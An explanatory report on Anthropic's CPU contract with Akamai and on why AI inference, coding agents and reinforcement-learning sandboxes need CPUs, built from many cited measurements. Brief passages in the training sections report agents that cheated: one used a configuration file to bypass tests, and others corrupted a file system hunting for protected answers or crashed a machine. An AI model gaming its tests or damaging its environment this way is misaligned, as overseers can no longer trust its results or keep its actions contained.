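# Anthropic's CPU contract with Akamai and the demand for CPUs in AI services

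## The work of CPUs and GPUs in an AI service

On 24 September 2026, Akamai, an American content-delivery and cloud company, announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had committed to spend $11.6 billion on Akamai's cloud services over seven years. Akamai said the capacity is meant to meet "accelerating CPU workload demands" (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*).

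An AI service needs both CPUs and GPUs because they are good at different kinds of work and handle different parts of the service. The need for CPUs can seem odd at first, since large AI models run mostly on GPUs.

### Two kinds of processor

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor found in every laptop and server. It runs operating systems, databases, web servers and other ordinary programs. A server CPU has dozens of cores, which are independent units that each follow their own list of instructions. A core handles code with many branches well, such as code that opens a file if it exists or prints an error if a test fails. Cloud providers usually rent CPU time in vCPUs, and one vCPU is often half a core.

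A GPU (graphics processing unit) is much less flexible than a CPU, but it has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Other AI chips, such as Google's TPU, involve the same tradeoff.

Generating text is almost entirely arithmetic of this uniform kind. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and inference (running the trained model to produce an answer) means multiplying the input through them. The input is split into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, often shorter than a word. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of how fast such models respond, divides inference into two phases. In "prefill", the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In "decode", the model writes the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited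 by how fast the chip can read its memory.

GPUs have the advantage in both phases. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, sells a module with one CPU and two GPUs, and its specifications list memory bandwidth of up to 512 gigabytes a second for the CPU and 16,000 for the two GPUs together. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. If the model uses every parameter for every token, the processor has to read all 140 gigabytes to write one token. That takes the CPU at least 0.27 seconds and one of the GPUs about 0.018, so the CPU could write fewer than four tokens a second and the GPU about 57. Real services write more tokens a second by answering many users in a single pass over the parameters, but this adds arithmetic to each pass, which also favors the GPU.

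### One chat request

Suppose that someone types a question into a chat service. Details differ between companies, but the request passes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What happens | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | A web server accepts the connection and reads the message | CPU |
| Account check | Software looks up the user, the subscription and the remaining allowance | CPU |
| Tokenization | Software joins the conversation into one string and splits it into tokens | CPU |
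| Scheduling | The serving engine decides which requests to process together | CPU |
| Inference | The model reads the prompt and writes the answer | GPU, with a CPU starting each step |
| Returning the answer | Software turns tokens back into text and sends it to the user | CPU |
| Logging | Software records the usage for billing and saves the conversation | CPU |

The CPU appears in every row, but the GPU does most of the computing. The joining in the third row is simple text handling. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes how the software wraps each message in markers that show who wrote it, then converts the result into the numbers the model was trained on.

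The CPU keeps working once inference begins. For every token, it has to start the next piece of work on the GPU, handle the model's output, and check whether the answer has ended, according to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026). If the CPU is late, the GPU sits idle until the next instruction comes.

Engineers call the CPU in a GPU server the host, and they call tokenizing, scheduling and starting GPU work "host-side" work. Account checks and logging don't depend on the GPU, so they can run on any server the rest of the service can reach over a network.

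### One coding-agent request

An agent is an AI system in which a model works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools. In a tool call, the model sends other software a request, such as to run a program or fetch a web page. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that prevents a bad command from damaging anything outside it. A session is one agent's work for one user from start to finish, along with the files, conversation and other state the service keeps for it.

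Suppose now that a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the way a website handles dates. The service starts a sandbox with a copy of the project, and the session might go like this:

1. The model asks for every file that mentions dates. A CPU in the sandbox searches the project and returns the text.
2. The model writes a correction. The CPU saves it to the file.
3. The model asks for the tests. The CPU builds the program and runs a few hundred of them, which may take seconds or many minutes.
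4. Two tests fail. The model reads the error messages and writes a second correction, which the CPU saves.
5. The model asks for the tests again, and this time they pass.
6. The model writes a summary for the programmer, and the service saves the work and closes the sandbox.

Everything that happens in the sandbox is CPU work that the chat request didn't require. So is running the orchestrator, the program that passes messages between the model and the sandbox. While the tests run, the GPU is free to serve other users, but the programmer's sandbox still needs CPU and memory.

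The older CPU work also increases, because each of the six model calls in this short session needs its own tokenization and scheduling. Real sessions are often longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent applications on 4,641 requests and counted 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 and 25 per request. The sandboxes' working memory peaked at 28 gigabytes per session. In half of the applications, tools and their environments took roughly as much time as the model calls, or more.

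For a contract like Akamai's, the location of this work matters as much as its amount. In Chang and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the model runs on a GPU server and the sandbox runs on a physically separate machine, connected over a network. The sandbox machine needs no GPU and can use an ordinary processor. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents' tools on an Intel desktop processor.

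### What AI buyers ordered until 2025

Before agents became common, companies buying AI hardware got most of their CPUs inside GPU servers, where a few CPUs kept many GPUs supplied with work. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the DGX H100, a standard server in the years after 2022, has two 56-core Intel CPUs for eight GPUs. Its successors fill a whole rack and use NVIDIA's own Grace CPU. The GB300 has the same ratio of CPUs to GPUs as its predecessor, the GB200.

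| System | CPUs | GPUs | CPUs to GPUs | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 2 | 8 | 1 to 4 | 14 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 36 | 72 | 1 to 2 | 36 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 36 | 72 | 1 to 2 | 36 |

By late 2026, these figures are no longer a good measure of the CPU needs of AI. The ratio inside the GPU rack has not changed, as the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 again has 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs, according to TechInformed's *Nvidia turns Rubin into a full AI factory pitch*. But there is now also a separate rack of 256 CPUs for agents and for training on tasks that run software. NVIDIA launched the CPU in that rack, Vera, on 16 March 2026 and lists Anthropic among the recipients of the first systems (NVIDIA, 2026). A buyer who orders both racks has far more CPUs per GPU than either GPU system has on its own.

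The old proportions of CPUs to GPUs made sense given the prices. Chung and colleagues put a rented vCPU at $0.03 to $0.06 an hour and a cloud server with eight H100 GPUs at about $55, which makes a GPU roughly 100 to 200 times as expensive as a CPU core. Buyers concerned about spending therefore focused on the GPUs. Some users requested too few CPU cores as a result. In a university's records for 2024, the same researchers found students who had requested a single core with four or eight H100s.

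### Host work and tokenization

In 2026, several groups measured how much CPU work inference itself creates and found that tokenization mattered more than engineers had assumed.

The cause is a saving in GPU work. Each time an agent calls the model, it sends the entire conversation again, plus a little new text. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions in which the median call carried some 119,000 tokens that the model had processed before and only 875 new ones. Serving software therefore keeps the results of the earlier processing in a "prefix cache", so the GPU processes only the new part. But the software looks up these results by token number, so the tokenizer must first convert the whole conversation into tokens. Zhang and Cao (2026) point out in *TokTier* that a cache hit therefore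 reduces the GPU's work but not the tokenizer's.

Tokenizing only the new text and attaching the result to the old tokens can produce errors, because added text can change the tokens just before it. If a passage ends in "un" and the next piece begins with "usual", the correct result may be one token for "unusual" instead of two. Some software, such as NVIDIA's Dynamo, reuses old tokens up to a point where this cannot happen, like the end of a completed chat message, and tokenizes the rest.

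Siavashi and colleagues timed the effect in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, on one H100. They measured what share of the wait for the first token of the answer went to tokenization:

| Model and prompt | Nothing in the cache | Most of the prompt in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, 40,500 tokens | 1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 130,000 tokens | 2% | 67% |

Adiletta and colleagues repeat the 49% figure as "up to 49%", which is right for the Qwen workload but is not the highest share in the original paper. Chung and colleagues reported roughly 80% for long cached prompts in large batches. These are shares of the wait for the first token, and they are lower as shares of the time for the whole answer. They rise mainly because the GPU's part of the wait shrinks, while the tokenizer does the same work with a full cache as with an empty one.

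Too few CPU cores can waste a lot of GPU time. Chung and colleagues loaded servers of four and eight GPUs with long prompts and varied the number of cores. With only one more core than GPUs, the first token took 1.47 to 7.11 times as long to arrive as with ample cores, and some configurations with too few cores failed to answer within the 200-second limit. The tokenizer was competing for cores with the processes that start work on the GPUs. GPUs that share one model must repeatedly wait for each other, so a late start on one delays them all.

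The researchers see a risk of slowdown with fewer than about four to eight CPU cores per GPU. A complete DGX H100 has 14 per GPU, so the shortage is mostly a problem for customers who rent part of a server. They can fix it cheaply, because 16 more vCPUs would add about 1.5% to the price of the eight-GPU server.

Tokenization for a large fleet could take more hardware than that, but the amount depends heavily on the software. Siavashi and colleagues tested a single front end, the program that tokenizes requests and passes them to the GPUs, on a machine with 96 hardware threads. With prompts of 121,000 tokens and the default tokenizer, it could keep up with only two GPUs. A faster tokenizer called gigatoken, which also runs on the CPU, raised this to 32. The team's own program, which tokenizes on a GPU, raised it to 56.

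These results suggest that host work is unlikely to explain an $11.6 billion order. Host work grows with agents' long conversations, but a better tokenizer can remove most of its largest part, and the part that starts GPU work has to stay in the GPU server, where Akamai's CPUs would not help. However, the measurements come from open-source software, and a company of Anthropic's size may run something quite different.

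### Four kinds of CPU work

Akamai's phrase "CPU workload demands" could cover host work as well as three other kinds of work that don't need a GPU in the same machine.

Agents' tools are the searches, builds, tests and other programs in the coding example. The amount of CPU these tools need depends on how many sessions are open at once, how much CPU each session reserves, and how much of the time the session is computing.

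Training environments are also sandboxes, but no customer is waiting for their results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model according to how well it did. If the task is to repair a program, each attempt needs an environment in which to run that program. NVIDIA, which sells CPUs for this purpose, describes thousands to millions of these environments running in parallel, often with one CPU core each.

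Ordinary service software includes the account checks, databases, logs and web servers in the chat example. Any large internet company needs these, and demand for them grows with the number of users and requests, even if nobody uses agents.

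## November 2025: measurements of CPU time in AI agents

Much of the case that agents' tools create demand for CPUs goes back to *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* by Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025), a study from Georgia Tech and Intel first posted in November 2025. Intel employs two of the current version's authors, and Raj did the work during an internship there. The result suits Intel, which sells CPUs, so the choices behind it deserve a close look. The team has published its code.

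The most widely repeated figure from the study's first version was 90.6%, for the share of an agent's running time taken by tools. Arm's *The Agentic Inflection Point*, which promotes the company's own CPU, presents it as the share of agents' delay that comes from CPU operations. But it was the highest result, from one kind of agent that searches a very large collection of documents. The researchers have since revised the study and rerun the tests on other machines, and the results now differ a lot between agents.

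### Five agents on two machines

The first machine in the current version pairs a 64-core Intel CPU with an NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The second pairs a 72-core NVIDIA Grace CPU with an H200, a faster GPU. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each test five times.

| Agent | Work outside the model | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Search through 115 GB of web text | Retrieval: 81–89% |
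| Chemistry | Programs that analyze molecules | Tools: 85–88% for heavy molecules |
| Coding | Bash commands and Python programs | Running code: 25–38% on the first machine, up to 65% on the second |
| Web search | Fetching pages and summarizing them | Tools: over half in some tests (first version) |
| Calculator use | Calls to the WolframAlpha service | Model: 88% on the first machine, 77% on the second |

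Retrieval takes so long because the agent compares each question with every stored passage. The collection is too big for the GPU's memory, so the search runs on the CPU. The calculator agent's tool takes very little time because it is a short call to someone else's server, and the model does nearly everything else.

The coding agent, the closest of the five to Anthropic's Claude Code, spent a large share of its time running tools, but that share was well below the figure Arm displays.

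### What a faster GPU changes

In both the coding and the calculator agent, the model took a smaller share of the time on the machine with the faster GPU. Suppose a task needs 10 seconds of model time and 5 seconds of tool time, so tools take 33% of the total. If a new GPU makes the model four times faster, model time falls to 2.5 seconds and tool time stays at 5, so tools take 67%.

In general, if the model takes *m* seconds, the tools take *t* seconds and the GPU becomes *s* times faster, the tools' share of the total time is *t* / (*t* + *m*/*s*). As *s* grows, this share rises toward 100%, but the task can never take less than *t* seconds. In the example, even an infinitely fast GPU would make the task only three times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is the basis of the argument that faster GPUs move the bottleneck to CPUs.

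Each task still needs 5 seconds of CPU work in this example, but the faster GPU can keep more CPU cores busy. Suppose the GPU handles one model call at a time and always has another session waiting, and each tool occupies one core. The old GPU completes 6 tasks a minute, which create 30 seconds of tool work, enough for half a core. The new GPU completes 24 tasks a minute, which create 120 seconds of tool work and need two cores. Faster GPUs therefore raise the demand for CPUs if customers use them to run more agent tasks. If the number of tasks stays the same, the same CPU work happens sooner.

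The two machines have different CPUs as well as different GPUs, so they are not a clean test of this. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect better in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*. They recorded the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Flash model and replayed them with shorter or longer delays while actually running the tools. In a coding test with two cores for the tools, the tools hit their CPU limit in 41% of the scheduler's time slots with the slowest replies and in 78% with replies three times as fast. Extra cores helped more when the model was fast. Going from two cores to eight made the whole task 1.88 times as fast with quick replies, but only 1.09 times as fast with slow ones. For a web-search agent, extra cores made almost no difference at any speed.

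That supports the mechanism, at least for coding. Whether the bottleneck moves depends on how AI companies use faster GPUs. If they run larger models or let models reason for longer, model time goes back up.

### Why throughput stops rising

An operator with many customers cares about throughput, the number of requests that a machine finishes per second. Raj and colleagues measured it by sending batches of up to 128 requests at once. While some cores are idle, they can process extra requests, so throughput rises. Once all the cores are busy, extra requests mostly make everyone wait longer.

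In the first version, which used a 48-core Intel CPU, the web-search agent's summarizing step took 2.9 seconds on average with 64 requests and 6.3 seconds with 128. If all the summaries run at once, that is about 22 summaries a second with 64 requests and 20 with 128, so the larger batch did not increase this step's throughput. Across the web-search, retrieval and coding agents, the last doubling of the batch raised total throughput by only 8 to 10%.

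Sharing a core also slows programs down, because the operating system has to keep switching between them and each switch pushes useful data out of the core's cache. The retrieval agent's throughput stalled beyond 32 requests, which the researchers attributed to the cache and the disk. The GPU slowed down too. The web-search agent's model step went from 2.6 to 3.9 seconds, partly because the GPU must keep the state of every open request in its memory.

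Some of the apparent CPU shortage comes from software. In the current version, 128 web-search requests on the Grace machine took 95.5 seconds when they ran as threads of one Python program and 53.1 seconds as separate programs. Python normally lets only one thread per program run Python code at a time. An operator who saw only the slower result might buy more cores when a small software change would be enough.

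The researchers also propose two scheduling methods. The first, COMB, splits a large batch into smaller ones, so that the first customers don't have to wait for the rest. They tested it on a third machine, which has only 16 cores. When 64 web-search requests ran together, they finished after 51.5 seconds. When COMB ran them as two groups of 32, the first group finished after 26.4 seconds and the second after 51.7.

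COMB can also start the second group's tools while the first group is using the GPU. On the 16-core machine, this raised the first group's time to 40.1 seconds because the two groups competed for cores. The overlap worked better on the 48-core machine used in the first version, where an earlier form of the method cut the 90th-percentile completion time for web-search requests by a quarter. Without the overlap, the same method cut the median time from 11.2 to 5.3 seconds for web search, from 42.9 to 22.1 for retrieval and from 65.1 to 37.8 for coding.

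The second method, MAS, is for services that receive a mix of CPU-heavy and GPU-heavy requests. A request that needs only the model can get stuck behind many others waiting for CPU cores. MAS therefore gives the two types separate queues and limits, plus a shared reserve for overflow. On the 16-core machine, with a quarter of the requests GPU-heavy, it made the median GPU-heavy request up to 10.1 times faster and raised throughput by at most 6%.

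Both methods mainly change who waits and add little capacity. They help an operator that has promised quick answers, but a company that needs to finish more work per second still needs more cores, faster cores or more efficient tools.

### Time shares and cores

The 65% figure is a share of elapsed time, so it doesn't show whether a lot of CPUs are needed. Elapsed time includes time spent waiting, and a second with one busy core counts the same as a second with 72.

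In the first version of the study, the researchers counted some waiting as tool processing on CPUs. The chemistry agent spent 4 to 10 seconds per task finding, downloading and reading papers, and the calculator agent waited for WolframAlpha's servers. The researchers also found that many WolframAlpha calls or page downloads could run in parallel with almost no slowdown, which suggests that these operations need very little local CPU.

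The study's energy measurements are a better guide to how hard the CPU works. On the Grace machine, the researchers subtracted the power that the chips draw when idle and compared what was left:

| Agent | CPU's share of energy above idle |
|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 61% at every batch size |
| Chemistry | 35–40% for batches of up to 8, 60% at 32, 42% at 128 |
| Coding | 10–16% for batches of up to 8, 33% at 128 |
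| Calculator use | 11–18% |

For retrieval, the CPU accounted for most of both the time and the energy. For coding, running code took up to 65% of the time on this machine, but with small batches the CPU used at most 16% of the energy. This would be expected if a single test program keeps a core or two busy while the other 70 are idle. The energy figures are rough because the researchers calculated the CPU's power by subtracting the GPU's from that of the whole module.

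*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured CPU use directly while Claude Code ran software repair tasks with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Excluding start-up, tools took 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM. Average CPU use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so CPU use was lower with GLM even though tools took a larger share of the time. A Haiku task lasted 5.8 minutes on average, so at 13.2% of one core it used less than a minute of CPU time.

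Zheng and colleagues concluded that memory runs out before CPU does. Some tasks briefly needed 2 to 4 GB, so a machine with 128 GB could safely hold 32 to 64 of them, and that many would use less than 36% of its 24 cores. That CPU figure is an average, and a test run can occupy more than one core for a few seconds. Their headline finding was that 55 to 60% of task time went to "OS-level execution", but more than half of that was spent starting the container and the agent, which happens once per task.

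Choi and colleagues compared time and CPU use for three kinds of agent on one machine:

| Agent | Local tools' share of time | Average CPU use, in cores |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 62% | 0.86 |
| Coding | 39% | 0.22 |
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.14 |

The web-search agent was among the slowest and used the least CPU, because it spent about half its time waiting for other companies' servers. The paper criticizes Raj and colleagues for identifying the CPU as a bottleneck mainly from throughput, without measuring how much CPU each task used. The criticism is fair, although the summarizer's slowdown at 128 requests is hard to explain without a shortage of cores.

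A long tool step may also be a reason to buy faster cores rather than more cores. In eight experiments with coding agents, Adiletta and colleagues found that the core's clock frequency had the largest effect on how long the tools took, while memory latency hardly mattered. More cores help once many agents compete for them. In Intel's *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, Eibschitz Segal cites an analysis of 739 Claude Code conversations in which CPU work and waiting made up less than 1% of the delay for a single request and as much as 15% for 32 simultaneous requests. Most of the increase came from queueing.

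According to the same article, GPUs serving agents that run code do useful work only 50 to 60% of the time, because they are idle while the tools run. This idle time is expensive for a company that dedicates a GPU to a few agents, but much less so for a large service that shares its GPUs among many users.

### Small models and CPU-heavy tools

Two further choices in the study of Raj and colleagues could have made the CPU look more important than it is in commercial services.

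The researchers shortened web pages with LexRank, a 2004 method that picks out the most central sentences and runs on a CPU. A language model could do the same job on a GPU. They preferred LexRank because it cannot invent facts and its summaries score nearly as well as a language model's on a standard measure of word overlap. But their evidence on invented facts is a 2020 study of models far weaker than today's. The choice may not matter much here, since Choi and colleagues also used LexRank and still found that local work took only 10.5% of the time.

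Exact search probably matters more. Many systems use approximate search, which checks only part of the collection, but the researchers chose exact search because an earlier study had found that it led to better answers. If approximate search were ten times faster, a retrieval share of 85% would drop to 36%.

The second choice is model size. On the same GPU, a larger model usually takes longer to write each token, so tests with small models overstate the tools' share of the running time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compares three Qwen models on the same scientific tasks. Tools took 70% of the time with the 35-billion-parameter model, 59% with the 122-billion one and 55% with the 397-billion one. The tools' share did fall as the models got larger, but an elevenfold increase in size reduced it by only about a fifth.

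With Claude Sonnet 5, tools took 73% of the time, more than with any of the Qwen models. On the three tasks that required a specialist program, Sonnet 5 made 14 tool calls per run, compared with 31 for the largest Qwen, but spent longer running code in each step. A more capable model can apparently do more work in each call. The sandbox included a GPU, so part of this tool time was not CPU time.

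Three other studies measured how agents' time is divided. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with two open models on five sets of tasks. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the coding-session trace that Siavashi and colleagues cite, which records 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several agent frameworks that call a model over the network.

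| Study | Models | Tools' share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash | 20%, 35% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters | 2–29% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly frontier models | 60% |
| Choi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.5–62% |
| *AgentLens* | Remote models | 22–43% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Qwen models, Claude Sonnet 5 | 55–73% |

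The balance between model time and tool time depends mostly on what the agent is doing, as in Chang and colleagues' ten applications. Yuan and colleagues found the highest tool shares in a set of general assistant tasks, where the agent often had to wait for web pages. Model size does not explain the spread, because their models were about the same size as the largest in the Georgia Tech and Intel study, yet took 71 to 98% of the time. Souvik Kundu of Intel is an author of both papers, so Intel's interests are unlikely to explain the difference.

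The trace from Zhu and colleagues is the most relevant to a company like Anthropic because it records real work with strong models. Tools took 60% of the time between a user's request and the final answer, close to the highest coding figure in the Georgia Tech and Intel study. Small models alone therefore don't explain why tools take so much of the time.

But such a share is a poor measure of CPU use. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls in the trace and 85% of the tool time. In Codex, 304 of the 342 hours of measured tool execution came from a tool that often just waits for an earlier command to finish. That command may have been compiling a program on every core of the machine or waiting for a job on another computer. The trace records how long these calls took but not how much CPU they used.

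## Reinforcement learning on tasks that run software, 2025–2026

Training an agent requires running many of the same programs as serving one, because in reinforcement learning each attempt at a task, called a rollout, needs its own sandbox.

### One training round

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how Amazon trains coding agents. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a set of tasks. Each has a bug report, a copy of the project from before the fix, and tests. For every rollout, a CPU server starts a container from an image, which is a package with the project and all the software it needs.
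2. The model asks for commands and file edits, reads the results and decides what to do next. On SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug fixes, this takes 30 to 50 turns, according to Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*.
3. The training software copies the model's changes into a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. The result becomes the rollout's score, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
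4. The service deletes both sandboxes, so the next rollout starts from the original files.
5. GPUs adjust the model's parameters to make successful behavior more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

Models sometimes cheat in the third step. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a configuration file to bypass the tests, and the training software now leaves such files out of the changes it copies.

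The model attempts each task several times because the update depends on comparing the attempts. Amazon uses group relative policy optimization. In its standard form, an attempt with score *r* gets the weight (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the average score for that task and *s* is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, although the sandboxes used just as much CPU.

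### From rollouts to CPU cores

If all the rollouts in a round run at once, they reserve this much CPU:

tasks per round × attempts per task × vCPUs per sandbox

For illustration, 512 tasks with 16 attempts each and 2 vCPUs per sandbox need 512 × 16 × 2 = 16,384 vCPUs, or about 8,192 cores.

Memory limits can increase the number of servers needed. Amazon's sandboxes usually have 2 vCPUs and 8 GB of memory. Yan and colleagues calculate that one type of server with 96 vCPUs has enough CPU for 46 of them but enough memory for only 21. The 8,192 sandboxes in the example would therefore need 391 of these servers, instead of the 179 needed if CPU were the only limit.

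The formula also leaves out the second sandboxes for testing and any other training runs at the same company. Amazon had up to 27 runs going at once. Some developers also keep starting new rollouts until they have enough tasks on which the attempts got different scores. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one such run in which a step had up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the chosen batch size.

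However, most reserved CPU is idle most of the time. In sampled Amazon runs, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. A separate sample of 198 sandboxes used 10.5% of their reserved CPU on average. An operator can therefore overcommit, or reserve more CPU in total than the server has, on the assumption that the sandboxes won't all need it at once.

Amazon doesn't overcommit, but the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek does so heavily. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU they request. One unit of its system, with about 30,000 cores, has held about 380,000 sandboxes at once, or about 13 per core. At that density, the 8,192 sandboxes in the example would need only about 650 cores. Sharing cores can therefore affect CPU demand as much as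 the number of rollouts does.

Even without overcommitting, training may not need many CPUs per GPU. In Amazon's controlled experiments, runs on 16 GPUs kept 64 or 128 rollouts in progress. At 2 vCPUs each, the rollouts need 8 to 16 vCPUs per GPU, or roughly 4 to 8 cores, not counting the sandboxes for tests. A DGX H100 has 14 cores per GPU. Yan and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes at 1.7 to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs.

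A small run can work without separate CPU servers. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a run with room for 252 sandboxes at once, which used spare CPU and memory on a GPU server the team was already renting. This added essentially no cost. Renting the same capacity separately for the 70-hour run would have cost about $3,500 to $6,300, based on two of the prices the paper lists ($0.20 and $0.36 an hour for 4 vCPUs and 16 GB).

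### Sandbox systems at large developers

Large developers mostly put sandboxes on separate CPU servers, partly for safety. DeepSeek's sandboxes run code that nobody has checked, so the company allows only one network path between them and its GPU servers. Huang and colleagues describe one agent that corrupted a file system while looking for protected answers, and another that crashed its machine's operating system by searching every file on it.

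Separate servers also protect unfinished work. DeepSeek often interrupts a training job to give its GPUs to another job. Since version 4.1 of its model, the program that controls each rollout has run on the CPU side, so the rollout can resume when GPUs are available again. While it waits, the system can pause the sandbox and free most of its memory.

One unit of DeepSeek's system has almost 160 CPU servers and creates about 3 million sandboxes a day. Demand is very uneven, and a single job may request 32,000 sandboxes. The peak of 380,000 open sandboxes is probably far above the average, because staying at that level with 3 million new sandboxes a day would require each to last about three hours on average, and the median lasts only 16 to 17 minutes. When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80% full, it sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines.

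Other developers also seek capacity beyond their own servers. The Beam model's developers needed sandboxes from several locations and providers, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has rented sandboxes from Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's *Deep Dive* reports hundreds of thousands of simultaneous containers for Kimi, but that figure combines sandboxes for training with those for users.

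Moonshot used a system called AgentENV to run sandboxes for its Kimi K3 model. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter codepointer that summarizes Moonshot's technical report, reports that training and evaluation created 51.2 million sandboxes from 1.5 million images. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model to compute, so AgentENV can pause it during the wait. A paused sandbox uses no CPU or memory and resumes in 49 milliseconds.

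| Developer | Sandboxes | Starting speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 380,000 at once in one unit | Over 5,000 created per second |
| Amazon | 3.13 million in two weeks, up to 11,858 at once | Median of 4.1 seconds if the server has the image, 17.4 if not |
| Moonshot | 51.2 million for Kimi K3 | 0.05 seconds to resume a paused one |
| Alibaba | Hundreds to thousands at once per training step | Under a minute in over 99.99% of cases, after improvements |

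Counts like these are not enough to estimate CPU use unless the size of the sandboxes is known. Amazon's peak of 11,858 sandboxes reserved only about 1,200 vCPUs, because each sandbox had a tenth of one. A group of its training runs with up to 1,728 rollouts in progress would have reserved about 3,500 vCPUs at the usual sandbox size.

The Chinese developer Kuaishou runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, according to *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). MiniMax, also Chinese, has a system called Forge that puts agents and their environments in a separate module, which can be scaled independently of training and inference, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

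None of these figures measures Anthropic's training. Yan and colleagues cite a February 2026 post by Anthropic, but it is about how infrastructure affects coding evaluation results. Other companies' figures are a poor basis for estimating Anthropic's needs because they vary widely. Amazon usually reserves a full core per sandbox, while DeepSeek fits about 13 sandboxes on one core.

### GPUs that wait for rollouts

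In synchronous training, the simplest form, the model is updated only after every rollout in the batch has finished, so a few slow rollouts can leave most of the GPUs idle. *ROSE* (Gao et al.) reports that in its synchronous tests, three-quarters of the rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage.

Sandboxes cause some of the slow rollouts. *RollArt*, by many of the same researchers from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports timings from training a small model on 32 GPUs. A normal round took 366 seconds, of which generating text took 54%, updating the model 23% and starting the containers 15%. When some containers failed to start in time, the round took 513 seconds, and starting containers took up 78% of the rollout stage. In Alibaba's production training, such failures happened about once in ten rounds.

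More CPU cores would fix only part of this. Starting a container uses CPU, but when many containers download large images at once, they also overload the network and disks. Alibaba solved most of the problem by storing copies of the images closer to the servers. DeepSeek's servers load only the parts of an image that a program reads, which came to 4 to 13% of the data in its samples. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes with this method, compared with more than 60 when the servers downloaded full images first.

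Asynchronous training can reduce the remaining waiting at two points, the first of which is within the rollout stage. Some systems move all rollouts forward together, so every sandbox has to finish its command before the model writes the next command for any of them. If each rollout moves at its own pace, the GPUs can work on those that are ready. *Part II* (2025), a paper on a training system called ROLL Flash, reports that this cut training time from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on software tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

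The second point is between rollouts and updates. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which one group of GPUs keeps producing rollouts while another updates the model with those that have finished. A slow rollout joins a later update. Some rollouts therefore come from an older version of the model, which can make them less useful for training. In *RollArt*, Gao and colleagues found that overlapping the two stages made a round 1.52 times as fast as synchronous training, and their full system made it 2.05 times as fast. Allowing rollouts to be two versions old instead of one sped up early progress but slightly slowed later progress.

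Using separate groups of GPUs to generate rollouts and train the model can be too expensive for a small team. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) uses the same GPUs for both. Once enough rollouts have finished, it pauses new requests to the model, updates it, and then continues the unfinished rollouts. This was about twice as fast as synchronous training.

These methods can increase the demand for CPUs. A system that replaces each finished rollout with a new one keeps many sandboxes open all the time. Alibaba's system can also start more rollouts than it needs and stop the slowest ones once it has enough. In a test on math tasks, this made the rollout stage up to 1.62 times as fast, but the stopped rollouts also used CPU time.

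Asynchronous training doesn't remove all the waiting. In one of Alibaba's production runs, with more than 3,000 GPUs, the update stage still spent up to 62% of a round waiting for rollouts. Sandboxes were only one cause. The longest answers were more than five times the average length, and some rollouts took over 40 times the average number of turns.

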